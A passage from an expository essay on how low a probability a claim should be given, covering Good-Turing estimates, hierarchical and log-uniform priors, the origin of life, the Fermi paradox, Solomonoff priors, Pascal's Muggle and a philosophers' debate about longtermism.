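Any particular unseen kind gets almost no probability, even when the unseen kinds together get a lot. For example, it can be quite probable that the next animal will be of a new kind, while every specific guess about that kind is extremely improbable.

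Assigning probabilities to kinds we can't yet name may seem incoherent, so Zabell assigns them to patterns instead, using work by the mathematician John Kingman. We can understand a pattern such as "the first and third animals are of one kind, and the second is of another" before we know what the kinds are. If the order in which we catch the animals doesn't matter, all patterns with the same group sizes get the same probability. Kingman found a natural prior over such patterns, which leads to the two formulas above. With θ = 1, they match De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no known kinds.

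This justifies the form of the rule but not the value of θ. After 100 animals, the probability that the next is a new kind is about 1% if θ is 1 and about 12% if θ is 13.6. The animals already seen are evidence about θ. If θ is 1, we should expect about five kinds among the 100 animals, one of them seen only once. If θ is 13.6, we should expect about 29 kinds, 12 of them seen only once.

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next item is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen. If 100 specimens include 12 kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is 12/100, or 0.12. Turing noticed during his wartime codebreaking that such counts are informative, and Good developed the idea after the war.

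To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the 100 specimens and look at the last one. Its kind is missing from the other 99 only if it is the sole specimen of its kind. Twelve specimens are the sole ones of their kind, and each specimen is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last one is of a new kind is 12%. The probability for the next specimen we collect should be about the same.

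The estimate needs no prior, but it is unreliable for small samples. After one specimen, it gives a probability of 1 that the next will be of a new kind. If we have seen every kind in the sample at least twice, it gives zero, which is too low if there are rare kinds we have missed. It also assumes that we keep sampling in the same way, so a naturalist who switches from ground traps to nets in the treetops has to start a new count. And it gives only the total probability of all unseen kinds, so we can't work out the chance of a giant panda from a 12% chance of a new kind of animal.

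The counts for the other kinds can also matter when we know all the kinds. Zabell imagines a die that favours one face, while the other five are equally probable. In 100 throws, a one comes up 20 times. If each of the other faces came up 16 times, the one is probably the favoured face, and we should estimate its probability at about 0.2. But if the counts for the other faces were 40, 10, 15, 10 and 5, the two is clearly the favoured face. We should then pool the other five and estimate the probability of a one at 0.12. Johnson's rule would give the same answer in both cases, because it uses only the number of ones and the total number of throws.

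### A new class in a familiar family

A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound can be confident that other samples will melt at the same temperature, but an ornithologist who sees one blue bird of a new species should be less confident that the rest are blue. Laplace's rule assigns the same probability in both cases. De Morgan noticed this problem and wrote, in a passage Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, that previous experience of nature following uniform laws can make the first instance of a new case "furnish as strong a presumption as many instances would do".

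The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a claim about how uniform such classes are an overhypothesis. His example was a stack of bags of marbles. If every bag we have emptied contained marbles of a single colour, one marble from the next bag is good evidence about the rest of that bag. We can calculate this with a hierarchical prior, which has one level for the mix of colours in each bag and another for how that mix varies between bags, so that we can learn about a new bag from the old ones.

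Suppose each bag is either uniform, with marbles of only one colour, or mixed. A uniform bag is equally likely to be all black or all white, and in a mixed bag every share of black is equally likely. We don't know what fraction of bags are uniform, so we apply Laplace's rule to the bags. After emptying 20 bags and finding them all uniform, we give the next bag a 21/22 probability of being uniform. We then draw one marble from it, which is black. The probability stays at 21/22, because both types of bag had a 1/2 chance of giving us a black marble.

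If the bag is uniform, the next marble is certain to be black. If it is mixed, Laplace's rule gives 2/3. The overall probability of another black marble is therefore 21/22 + (1/22 × 2/3), which is 65/66. Different experience with earlier bags would give different answers:

| Bags emptied earlier | Probability that the second marble differs from the first |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 |
| 20, all mixed | about 1/3 |
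| 20, all uniform | 1/66 |
| 1,000, all uniform | about 1/3,000 |

So a single observation of a new class can justify a fairly low probability if we have enough experience of similar classes. But before we draw the first marble from a new bag, the old bags may tell us little about what colour it will be. If half of the old bags held black marbles and half held white, the probability that the first marble is black is still 1/2.

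Real classes are seldom perfectly uniform or evenly mixed, so statisticians often use a Beta(a, b) distribution to describe how the share varies between classes. If a and b are both 0.05, most classes have shares close to 0 or 1, and one black marble raises the probability of another from 50% to about 95%. If both are 10, most classes are roughly balanced, and one black marble raises it only to about 52%. Statisticians can use data from many classes to find the values of a and b that fit best.

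The method fails if the new class doesn't belong with the old ones. Pure crystalline compounds have sharp melting points, but many plastics soften gradually over a range of temperatures, so a chemist who treated a new plastic as another such compound would be overconfident. The method also needs a prior at the top level. We assumed there that every fraction of uniform bags was equally probable, which matters a great deal with two or three earlier bags but hardly at all with a thousand.

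### A rate that could have any order of magnitude

Sometimes we don't know even roughly how large a rate is. Suppose an event has probability p of happening on each trial, and we know only that p lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 1. A uniform prior gives a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ that p is below 10⁻¹⁰, because that range takes up one ten-billionth of the interval from 0 to 1. A log-uniform prior, the 1/p curve that Jaynes derived from changes of units, gives a probability of 1/2, because it makes each of the 20 tenfold ranges equally probable and 10 of them lie below 10⁻¹⁰.

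The uniform prior thus makes us almost certain that the event isn't extremely rare, though we have no evidence about it. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) describes Norton's objection that such priors represent ignorance as improbability. Someone who thinks that *The Tempest* could have any of 20,000 lengths might give each a probability of 1/20,000, but would have no reason to be surprised to learn that it has 16,633 words. But if they gave extremely low rates a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, they would be astonished to discover one, even though nothing they know justifies that reaction.

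A log-uniform prior takes very low rates seriously, but this doesn't make the event itself very improbable. The probability of the event on the next trial is the average of p:

| Prior for p | Probability that p is below 10⁻¹⁰ | Probability of the event on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/2 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 1/2 | about 2% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1 | 3/4 | about 1% |

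About nine-tenths of the average comes from values of p between 0.1 and 1. Extending the range down by another twenty orders of magnitude only halves the average. Someone who has no idea of the order of magnitude therefore can't give the event a probability of one in a billion without evidence against the higher rates.

The lower limit has much more influence on claims about the rate itself, and ignorance can't supply one.

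### How easily life begins

The rate at which life begins on habitable planets is the most thoroughly argued example of such a rate. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which seems to suggest that life begins easily. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life would begin on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brendon Brewer's *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traced this result to their uniform prior, which gives that claim a probability of 87% before any evidence.

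In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) assumed that life begins on a habitable planet at a constant average rate, λ, per billion years. They also allowed for a selection effect, since nearly four billion years passed after life began before anyone asked about its origin. If evolution always takes about that long, anyone asking this question must live on a planet where life began early, even if life hardly ever begins early.

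Suppose life had to begin within 3 billion years for us to be here by now, and actually began within 200 million. If λ is very high, such an early start was practically certain. If λ is very low, life probably began only once, and it was equally likely to do so at any point in the 3 billion years. The chance of its falling in the first 200 million was then 1/15. The early start is therefore 15 times more probable if life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner worked out this likelihood ratio for several sets of assumptions:

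| Scenario | Life began within | Life had to begin within | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 |
| Optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 |
| Conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 |

There is no direct evidence for the hypothetical scenario. The other two scenarios provide at most about four bits of evidence, too little to overcome a strong prior. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors for λ, the rate at which life arises per billion years, with λ going up to 1,000. A uniform prior over λ gives a probability of about 0.1% that λ is below 1. A uniform prior over the average waiting time, 1/λ, from a million to a trillion years, raises that probability to about 99.9%. Life's early start barely changes either figure.

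They preferred a log-uniform prior. With a range from 0.001 to 1,000, it gives a 50% probability that λ is below 1, and in the optimistic scenario the evidence lowers this to 12%. But the lower limit of 0.001 rules out the possibility that life starts on fewer than about one in 200 Earth-like planets. If we lower the limit to 10⁻²², which corresponds to about one origin in the observable universe, the same formula gives a probability of almost a third that life is rarer than one planet in 200.

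*On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018) accepts that we can't expect to find an absolute probability for λ without knowing the correct prior. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, also objects that the limits of a log-uniform prior are subjective. Kipping's response is to compare two hypotheses, that life typically begins quickly or slowly relative to the time for which Earth is habitable. The analysis treats the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown and looks for the lowest likelihood ratio in favour of a quick start. For the dates below, this minimum is T/2t, where T is the total time for which Earth is habitable, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the first evidence of life:

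| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum ratio in favour of a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 |
| Fossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Estimated date of the last common ancestor of all life | 4.2 | 13 |

The 2020 analysis, which used the Australian fossils and the zircons, also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence rarely evolves. The figure of 13 comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), which calls it the first formally strong evidence that life begins quickly in Earth-like conditions. Kipping adds that the date of the common ancestor may be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

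A ratio of 13, or about 3.7 bits, would move someone from 50% to 93%, but someone who started at one in a million would reach only 13 in a million. Kipping's method avoids choosing limits for λ, but we still need a prior for the two hypotheses before we can say how probable either is.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the selection effect. It argues that before life began, Earth was like any other lifeless planet of its type, so we should calculate the likelihoods as of that time. This gives a ratio above 10 in favour of life beginning easily. The weakness of this argument is that we are considering Earth because it produced us, so it isn't a random choice from among the lifeless planets.

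Brewer and colleagues tried to settle how to allow for this by conditioning on a particular observer existing and being the one, out of all observers, who is doing the reasoning. The resulting likelihood has three factors: the probability that anyone exists, the share of observers who would find their planet as old as ours, and the share of those who would find that life began as early as it did here. Brewer's earlier formula contained only the last factor, and a simplified version of Kipping's contains the last two. Both formulas are correct, but they use different facts as evidence.

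The fact that anyone exists at all is only weak evidence about the rate at which life arises. If there are N habitable planets, it counts only against rates so low that life would probably have arisen on none of them. This provides something like the lower limit that the log-uniform prior lacks, but only if we know N, which may be enormous. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out very low rates.

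Their approach differs sharply from one proposed by the statistician Radford Neal, which uses as evidence only the fact that someone with exactly our memories exists somewhere. Such a person is more likely to exist if more planets are inhabited, so the likelihood is proportional to the rate. A log-uniform prior then becomes a uniform posterior, with a 99.9% probability that life and then observers each arise in more than one case in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues think our existence alone can't justify such a strong conclusion.

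Finding life that began independently of ours would do much more to settle the question, because our existence requires life on Earth but not on a neighbouring planet. If Mars and Earth have the same rate λ, and λ is very low, the chance of a separate origin on Mars is proportional to λ. Discovering one would therefore multiply the odds favouring a rate of one in a thousand over one in a billion by a million.

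### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

Estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins. There are so many stars that even small fractions can give a large number of civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that expectation and the lack of any sign of other civilisations.

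In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each fraction in the Drake equation, as if we knew it. When they used distributions that reflected the uncertainty, they found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, even before taking into account that we have seen no signs of it.

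Suppose each of 100 billion stars has the same probability of producing a civilisation, and we give that probability a log-uniform prior from 10⁻²⁰ to 1. The prior's average is about 2%, so the expected number of civilisations is around two billion. Yet the probability that there are none is about 44%, because almost half of our credence is on rates below one in 100 billion. If we had treated the 2% average as the known rate, the probability of no civilisations would have been practically zero.

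The size of the effect depends on the distribution's lower limit. Raising that limit from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² reduces the probability of an empty galaxy from 44% to about 7%. Sandberg and colleagues have a strong case against multiplying best guesses, whichever limit is right. But their probability that we are alone is only as reliable as the evidence for the low end of their distributions, and one inhabited planet provides little evidence about the low end.

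### Possibilities missing from the list

A list of hypotheses can leave out the truth. The catch-all hypothesis is that the truth is not on the list. Suppose we give 99% to the only theory we have and 1% to the catch-all, then observe something that had a probability of one in 10,000 under the theory. If the observation had a probability of 1% under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to about 50%. Without a catch-all, the theory would have stayed at 100%, however badly it fitted the data.

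We can only guess at that 1%, the probability of the observation under "something else", because a theory nobody has thought of makes no predictions. If we had guessed one in a million, the probability of the catch-all would have fallen to about 0.01%. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, therefore preferred not to give it a definite number. We can still compare the named theories with one another, since the catch-all doesn't affect the ratios of their probabilities. But without a number for the catch-all, we can't say how probable any of them is, so we can't say that one is very improbable.

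In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) argues that we have to include a catch-all, because leaving it out amounts to being certain that our list is complete, and we shouldn't be completely certain of anything we haven't observed. Many philosophers think that the catch-all is uniquely hard to assign a credence to because its content is obscure. De Canson replies that the features that make it seem special don't make its credence harder to justify than any other. This is only limited reassurance, because de Canson also holds that no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other.

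When somebody thinks of a new theory, one option is to take its prior from the catch-all's share and leave the other theories' probabilities unchanged. This fits de Canson's view that becoming aware of a possibility means dividing up one that was already there. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* suggests a more radical revision, in which we reset our credences to what they would have been if we had known of the new possibility from the start. For example, chemists who spread their credence evenly over hypotheses about atoms would have to reassign their credences from scratch when they learned that atoms have parts. A probability that was very low because of how they had divided up the atomic hypotheses might not stay low.

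How much probability to reserve for theories nobody has thought of is partly an empirical question. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. His examples include Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, who missed such alternatives to their own nineteenth-century theories of heredity. If we found that 5 of the last 10 leading theories in a field had been replaced by one that nobody had considered, Laplace's rule would give the current theory a 50% chance of being replaced in the same way. One reply is that modern scientists search for alternatives far more thoroughly, so the old record exaggerates the risk.

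The Good-Turing estimate works better when cases are numerous and similar. If investigators have explained 100 equipment failures and 12 of the causes occurred only once, they should assign a probability of about 12% to the next failure having a cause that isn't on their list. There are far fewer rival theories of heredity to count, so the probability reserved for an unknown theory has to rest on a much rougher judgement.

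## How low a specific claim should start

Any specific claim needs a starting probability, including a theory that nobody had considered before. Adding detail to a claim can only lower its probability. How far it falls depends on the details and on how much probability the rival claims deserve.

### What each detail costs

The probability that claims A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Since the probability of B given A is never above 1, a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Adding a detail that has a 50% chance of being right, given everything before it, halves the claim's probability (a reduction of one bit), while adding a detail that follows from the rest leaves it unchanged.

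In a comment on *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, David Mathers contrasts the claim that there will be cars on Mars in 2120 with the claim that there will be a humanoid crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol. Suppose there is a 50% chance of robots on Mars by then, a 20% chance that some are humanoid if there are any, a 10% chance that a humanoid one stacks crates, and a 1% chance that one of those is nicknamed Carol. The whole description then has a probability of one in 10,000. Each figure must assume that the earlier details are true. If Mars had ten thousand crate-stacking humanoids, somebody would probably have nicknamed one Carol, so adding that detail would barely lower the probability.

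If a million detailed claims exclude one another, their probabilities add up to at most 1. Their average probability is therefore at most one in a million, and no more than 99 of them can be above 1%. This limits the set as a whole but doesn't determine which claims are more probable.

### The dart target

In *On Overconfidence* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander compares a claim to part of a dart target. Only an extraordinarily good player could have a one-in-a-million chance of missing the red half of a target, but even a poor player has that chance of missing the red if it covers all but a millionth of the target.

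Alexander imagines a Christian who says that Jesus either is God or isn't, so the chance is 50-50. An atheist could reply that Allah, Ahura Mazda, Vishnu and countless others are also candidates, including some man nobody has heard of. Grouping all of these together as "not Jesus" doesn't make the two options equally likely.

The Christian might then fall back on a broader claim, that there either is a Hell or isn't. Alexander answers that there are far more ways for a universe to lack a Hell than to have one. Hell requires separate mechanisms for telling good from evil, sending the souls of the wicked to a particular place, and punishing them there. A random arrangement of atoms would hardly ever produce all three.

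The argument about Hell is weaker than the one about rival gods. A being that judges people has an obvious reason to punish some of them, so we can't multiply three small probabilities as if the details were unrelated. The model of shaken atoms also assumes that nobody designed the universe, which the Christian denies. Both arguments concern only the starting probability. The Christian can offer scripture and testimony as evidence, and we would still have to work out how many bits of evidence they provide.

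### Picking out a hypothesis without evidence

*Privileging the Hypothesis* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a murder in a town of a million people where the police have almost no clues. A detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass, but nothing distinguishes him from anyone else in town, so his probability of guilt is about one in a million.

Two other detectives name people they dislike, one with black hair and one with blonde. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the scene, and since Snodgrass has brown hair, the police conclude that he did it. But if a quarter of the town has brown hair, this evidence raises the probability that he did it to only one in 250,000. The police reasoned as if the killer had to be one of the three people they were discussing.

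Yudkowsky also imagines a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Narrowing the search to ten boxes takes about 27 bits of evidence, and picking the right one with better than even odds takes only another four. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before any single box deserves attention.

Somebody who names a specific hypothesis may already have evidence that singles it out. A detective who names Snodgrass as a suspect, for example, may have heard the name from an informant whose word a court wouldn't accept. So it is worth asking why a hypothesis came up before dismissing it.

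Doubt about which theory in a set is right gives little reason to move probability to a theory outside the set. If biologists disagree about some part of evolutionary theory, a creationist may say that nobody knows which theory is right, so the answer could be intelligent design. But the biologists are unsure which evolutionary theory is right, and that doubt gives little support to intelligent design.

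Showing that someone has privileged a hypothesis is harder when we can't list the alternatives. Yudkowsky makes this accusation against collapse theories, on which measuring a quantum system makes all but one of its possible outcomes disappear. He favours the many-worlds view, on which they all occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had objected that many-worlds doesn't explain why we see outcomes with the frequencies we do. Yudkowsky replied that there "must be a trillion better ways" to answer that question than by adding a collapse. Nobody has listed a trillion ways, so his figure is a judgement about physics rather than a count like the population of Largeville.

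### Giving shorter programs more weight

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to measure how specific a hypothesis is. We write each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations it predicts, and give a program of k bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, the chance of generating those bits with k tosses of a fair coin. As long as no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

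*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains why description length is a natural measure of complexity. A mug with a word printed on it takes longer to describe than the same mug without the word. "One thousand 9s in a row" fully describes a thousand-digit number, but a random thousand-digit number usually has no description much shorter than the number itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

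*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through. An unknown rule turns every whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to know what it turns 0 into. About 288 quintillion rules fit these facts, and each possible answer for 0 appears in exactly one nineteenth of them. If we gave all rules equal probability, we would learn nothing about 0 from these facts, just as we learned nothing about the next beetle when we treated all sequences alike.

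Suppose instead that we use Solomonoff's weights, and that "leave the number unchanged" is a 10-bit program in our language. An instruction to look up the answers in a table also takes 10 bits, and writing out a table of 19 answers takes about 81 more. Each table then has a weight of only about 2⁻⁹¹, but there are about 2⁸¹ possible tables, so their total weight is about 2⁻¹⁰, the same as the simple rule's.

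Each observation eliminates 18 of every 19 remaining tables, while the simple rule keeps all its weight. After three observations, the odds favor the simple rule by 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1. The probability that 0 turns into 9 is then about 1 in 130,000, compared with 1 in 19 if we had treated all rules alike.

The formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the three observations if we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder, and it turns 0 into 9. If it takes 40 bits to write, it starts out about a billion times less probable than the simple rule. The observations don't change that ratio, because both rules fit them perfectly.

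### What program length leaves open

These results depend on the language. If the language used 10 bits for the complicated formula and 40 for leaving the number unchanged, the same observations would make us almost certain that 0 turns into 9. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language, because we can design a language with short codes for whatever the prior favours.

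Rathmanner and Hutter would use the basic instructions of an ordinary processor, which makes this kind of cheating harder. A programmer can define the letter j to mean some long random number, but the program translated into those instructions still has to contain the whole number. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the hypothesis, so the choice of language matters little when there is a huge amount of data. But if the translator takes 100 bits, a hypothesis's weight could differ between the two languages by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

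Ebtekar and colleagues instead measure length relative to the information someone already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play for someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, but someone who has never come across it needs the full text. On this approach, two people with different knowledge can reasonably start with different probabilities for the same claim.

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute. To find the shortest program that produces something, we would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever stop. This makes it especially hard to justify a very low probability. If we find a 50-bit program for a hypothesis, we know that the hypothesis has a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, but its weight could be much higher because there may be a much shorter program that we haven't found.

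We also can't judge program length by how simple something sounds in English. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that Thor sounds like a simple explanation for lightning, but a program simulating Thor's mind would be much longer than one simulating the equations of electromagnetism.

Long statements can be probable. "There is no humanoid crate-stacking robot called Carol on Mars" is longer than the statement it denies but far more probable. Solomonoff's penalty applies to individual programs, and the probability of a statement is the combined weight of all the programs that make it true. Adding a condition with "and" can only remove programs from that group, adding an alternative with "or" can only bring more in, and adding "not" replaces the group with all the other programs. "There will be another war" can be very probable even though every detailed account of that war is very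 improbable, because it combines the weight of all those accounts.

### Miscounting the possibilities

In 2015 Alexander imagined someone who gave Hillary Clinton one chance in 150 million of winning the next presidential election, because about 150 million Americans were eligible. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for Snodgrass, but the police knew nothing that set Snodgrass apart, whereas everybody knew that Clinton was a leading candidate. Alexander suggests starting from how often candidates with a similar lead in the polls go on to win, which might be about half the time. Learning that somebody is such a candidate then provides about 27 bits of evidence, which raises their chance of winning from one in 150 million to about one in two.

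Listing a hundred outcomes for Alexander's alien starship seemed to lower the chance of the aliens killing everybody to 1%, but someone who wanted a higher figure could list each method of killing as a separate outcome. The aliens might use heat, poison, a virus or an asteroid, and 99 such methods alongside the 99 harmless outcomes would raise the chance to 50%. The count doesn't support either figure, because we can get either one by choosing which outcomes to split.

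A claim can also look improbable because nobody has studied it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes doctors who found no research on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people. They announced that there was no evidence it could, and treated this as a reason to assume it couldn't. But many respiratory viruses spread between people, so this possibility wasn't narrow enough to need 20 bits of evidence before anyone took it seriously. Finding no studies lowers a claim's probability only if studies would probably exist if the claim were true.

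### Being in a position to affect vast numbers of people

*Pascal's Muggle* discusses a structural reason for giving some claims an extremely low prior. In its example, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save a googolplex of lives. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. If the stranger had promised to save only a googol of lives, the complexity of the story might have been enough to cancel the size of the promise, because a hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a short program can specify a googolplex, so the stranger can increase the promise much faster than the story's complexity grows.

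The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on the number of people affected, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Only a few people can be solely responsible for any one event, and only a few such events can determine any one person's fate. Yudkowsky allows ten of each, so a person chosen at random has a chance of at most 100/N of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. The penalty follows from a limit on how many people could hold such a position, whereas the count of eligible presidents does not.

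The penalty gives the stranger's offer a prior of about one in a googolplex. Cromwell's rule allows this prior because it is above zero, but no human could ever gather enough evidence to overcome it, so in practice it is no different from zero. Even if the stranger tears open the sky, it remains more probable that the witness is hallucinating than that the claim is true. Yudkowsky's sceptic must also reject a colleague's new theory of dark energy, however well it fits the data, because it implies that our descendants could create a googolplex of people and that we could affect whether they do.

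Evidence can overcome much smaller penalties. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived determine whether 10⁸⁰ centuries of life come about. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, or 226 bits below even odds. But our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, and Yudkowsky argues that just looking around a room gives us experiences that practically nobody but an early human would have.

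This shows that we are early humans rather than later inhabitants of a vast future, but not that the vast future will happen, because we would see the same room if humanity were about to die out. Whether the penalty still counts against a vast future depends on how we treat our own existence as evidence. Neal disagreed with Brewer and colleagues on the same question in the case of the origin of life.

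If the sky did tear open, Yudkowsky would question his original prior as well as the evidence. People with good priors should almost never see ten-billion-to-one evidence for something they had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If they do, they have more likely made a mistake than seen something so improbable, so they shouldn't simply multiply the two and settle on 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent, but defends it by arguing that nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply. He still rejects raising every tiny prior in advance to allow for error, because the probabilities of all the rival claims would then add up to more than 1.

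Some people remain extremely confident that the stranger is lying or mistaken. This is commonly called the "dogmatic" response, and *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers it the most promising justification for refusing to pay. The paper also accepts that a prior that penalises large effects could still lead us to take some long-shot gambles.

### Whether claims about the far future start very low

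In December 2025, Thorstad and another philosopher, Richard Yetter-Chappell, argued about the starting probability of ambitious claims about the far future. Longtermists think improving the far future should be a high priority, partly because so many people could live in it. The case for reducing extinction risk often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis. Yetter-Chappell describes this in *X-risk agnosticism* as the view that we live in a uniquely dangerous period, and that if we survive it, we can bring the risk down to a sustainably low level.

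Yetter-Chappell argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that this hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. If there is a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous, the expected stakes are also high, unless some opposite possibility cancels them out. To rule out high stakes, someone would have to show that the scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

Thorstad objected that longtermists had not given enough evidence to justify figures like 1%. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols. Thorstad would happily give that one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since countless strong claims about the far future exclude one another, most of them must have very low probabilities. Thorstad concludes that a very low probability is the default for such a claim, and that anyone who wants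 a higher one has to argue for it. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that imply the most valuable futures often combine four claims:

- the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, is about 10–20% this century;
- it will fall quickly within a few centuries;
- it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude;
- it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years.

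Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1% was only an illustration, and that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Yetter-Chappell added that it is "just stacking the deck" to treat our own priors as justified by default while the other side has to argue for theirs. Yetter-Chappell thinks Thorstad makes extreme assumptions too, apparently including that humanity could not settle other star systems within two thousand years.

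Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad agree on more than their tone suggests. Yetter-Chappell accepts that some claims deserve extremely low probabilities, and would dismiss the stranger's offer in *Pascal's Muggle* for that reason. Thorstad wrote that readers would rightly object to a paper that concluded, without adequate support, that the time of perils hypothesis has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They disagree about how large a share of the possibilities the hypothesis covers, and about whose starting probability should stand when neither has persuaded the other.

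Mathers thinks the hypothesis covers many more possibilities than the one about carols, because the risk could fall and stay low in many ways. People are also likely to work towards that outcome, since they generally want to survive, whereas hardly anybody wants endless carols. Mathers is not sure that Thorstad is wrong, but would probably disagree with a figure below one in 10,000.

We can make this disagreement more specific by asking how probable each of Thorstad's four claims is, given the ones before it. The right-hand column shows the value each would need if all four were equally probable:

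| Probability that all four claims are true | Probability of each claim, given the ones before it |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 6% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10²⁵ |

So a probability of 1% requires fairly generous estimates, but 10⁻¹⁵ requires at least one claim to have a probability of 1 in 5,600 or less, given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who believes that should be able to say which claim it is and why. The claims may also support one another. For instance, if the risk fell because people had spread to many distant settlements, that spread would also help to keep the risk low.

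A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argued that both sides must accept tiny probabilities, because giving a long future a reasonable chance seems to require an absurdly low probability of extinction in, say, the hundredth century. The commenter withdrew the objection after realising that the expected future would still be enormous if the risk fell much more slowly, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century.

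Laplace's rule produces this kind of decline even if the actual risk never falls. If the risk per century is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10,000 under the rule. If we were certain that the risk was 10% per century, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Almost all of the 1 in 10,000 comes from cases where the risk is already tiny today, so it doesn't support the time of perils hypothesis. But the 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ figure depends on being certain of the rate.

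Neither philosopher can settle the starting probability by appealing to a default. Thorstad's argument limits the average probability of the rival claims, but this claim could still be above that average. Yetter-Chappell is right that a vanishingly low probability needs support, but a lack of support for one doesn't justify 1%. Thorstad adds that longtermists make the same kind of allowance several times, for doubts about ethics and decision theory as well as about the future. If an argument needs three doubtful assumptions, and each has a 1% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

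## Earning a low probability from observation

A long record can justify a low probability without relying on anyone's default probability. If an event has had a great many chances to happen and never has, it is probably rare. How low a probability the record justifies depends mostly on the number of chances.

### What a run without a failure supports

If an event has the same probability, p, on each of n independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the p that makes this probability 5%, we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 600 smoke alarms all work when tested, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 200 alarms of that type are faulty.

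"With 95% confidence" means that any failure rate above 3/n would have produced a run with no failures less than 5% of the time. Someone who started with a flat prior would conclude that the rate has almost exactly a 95% probability of being below 3/n, but the confidence statement alone doesn't imply this. Laplace's rule gives the next trial a failure probability of 1/(n + 2), about a third of the upper limit.

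A claim of "at most one in a million per trial" therefore needs about three million trials without the event. If the event happens once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

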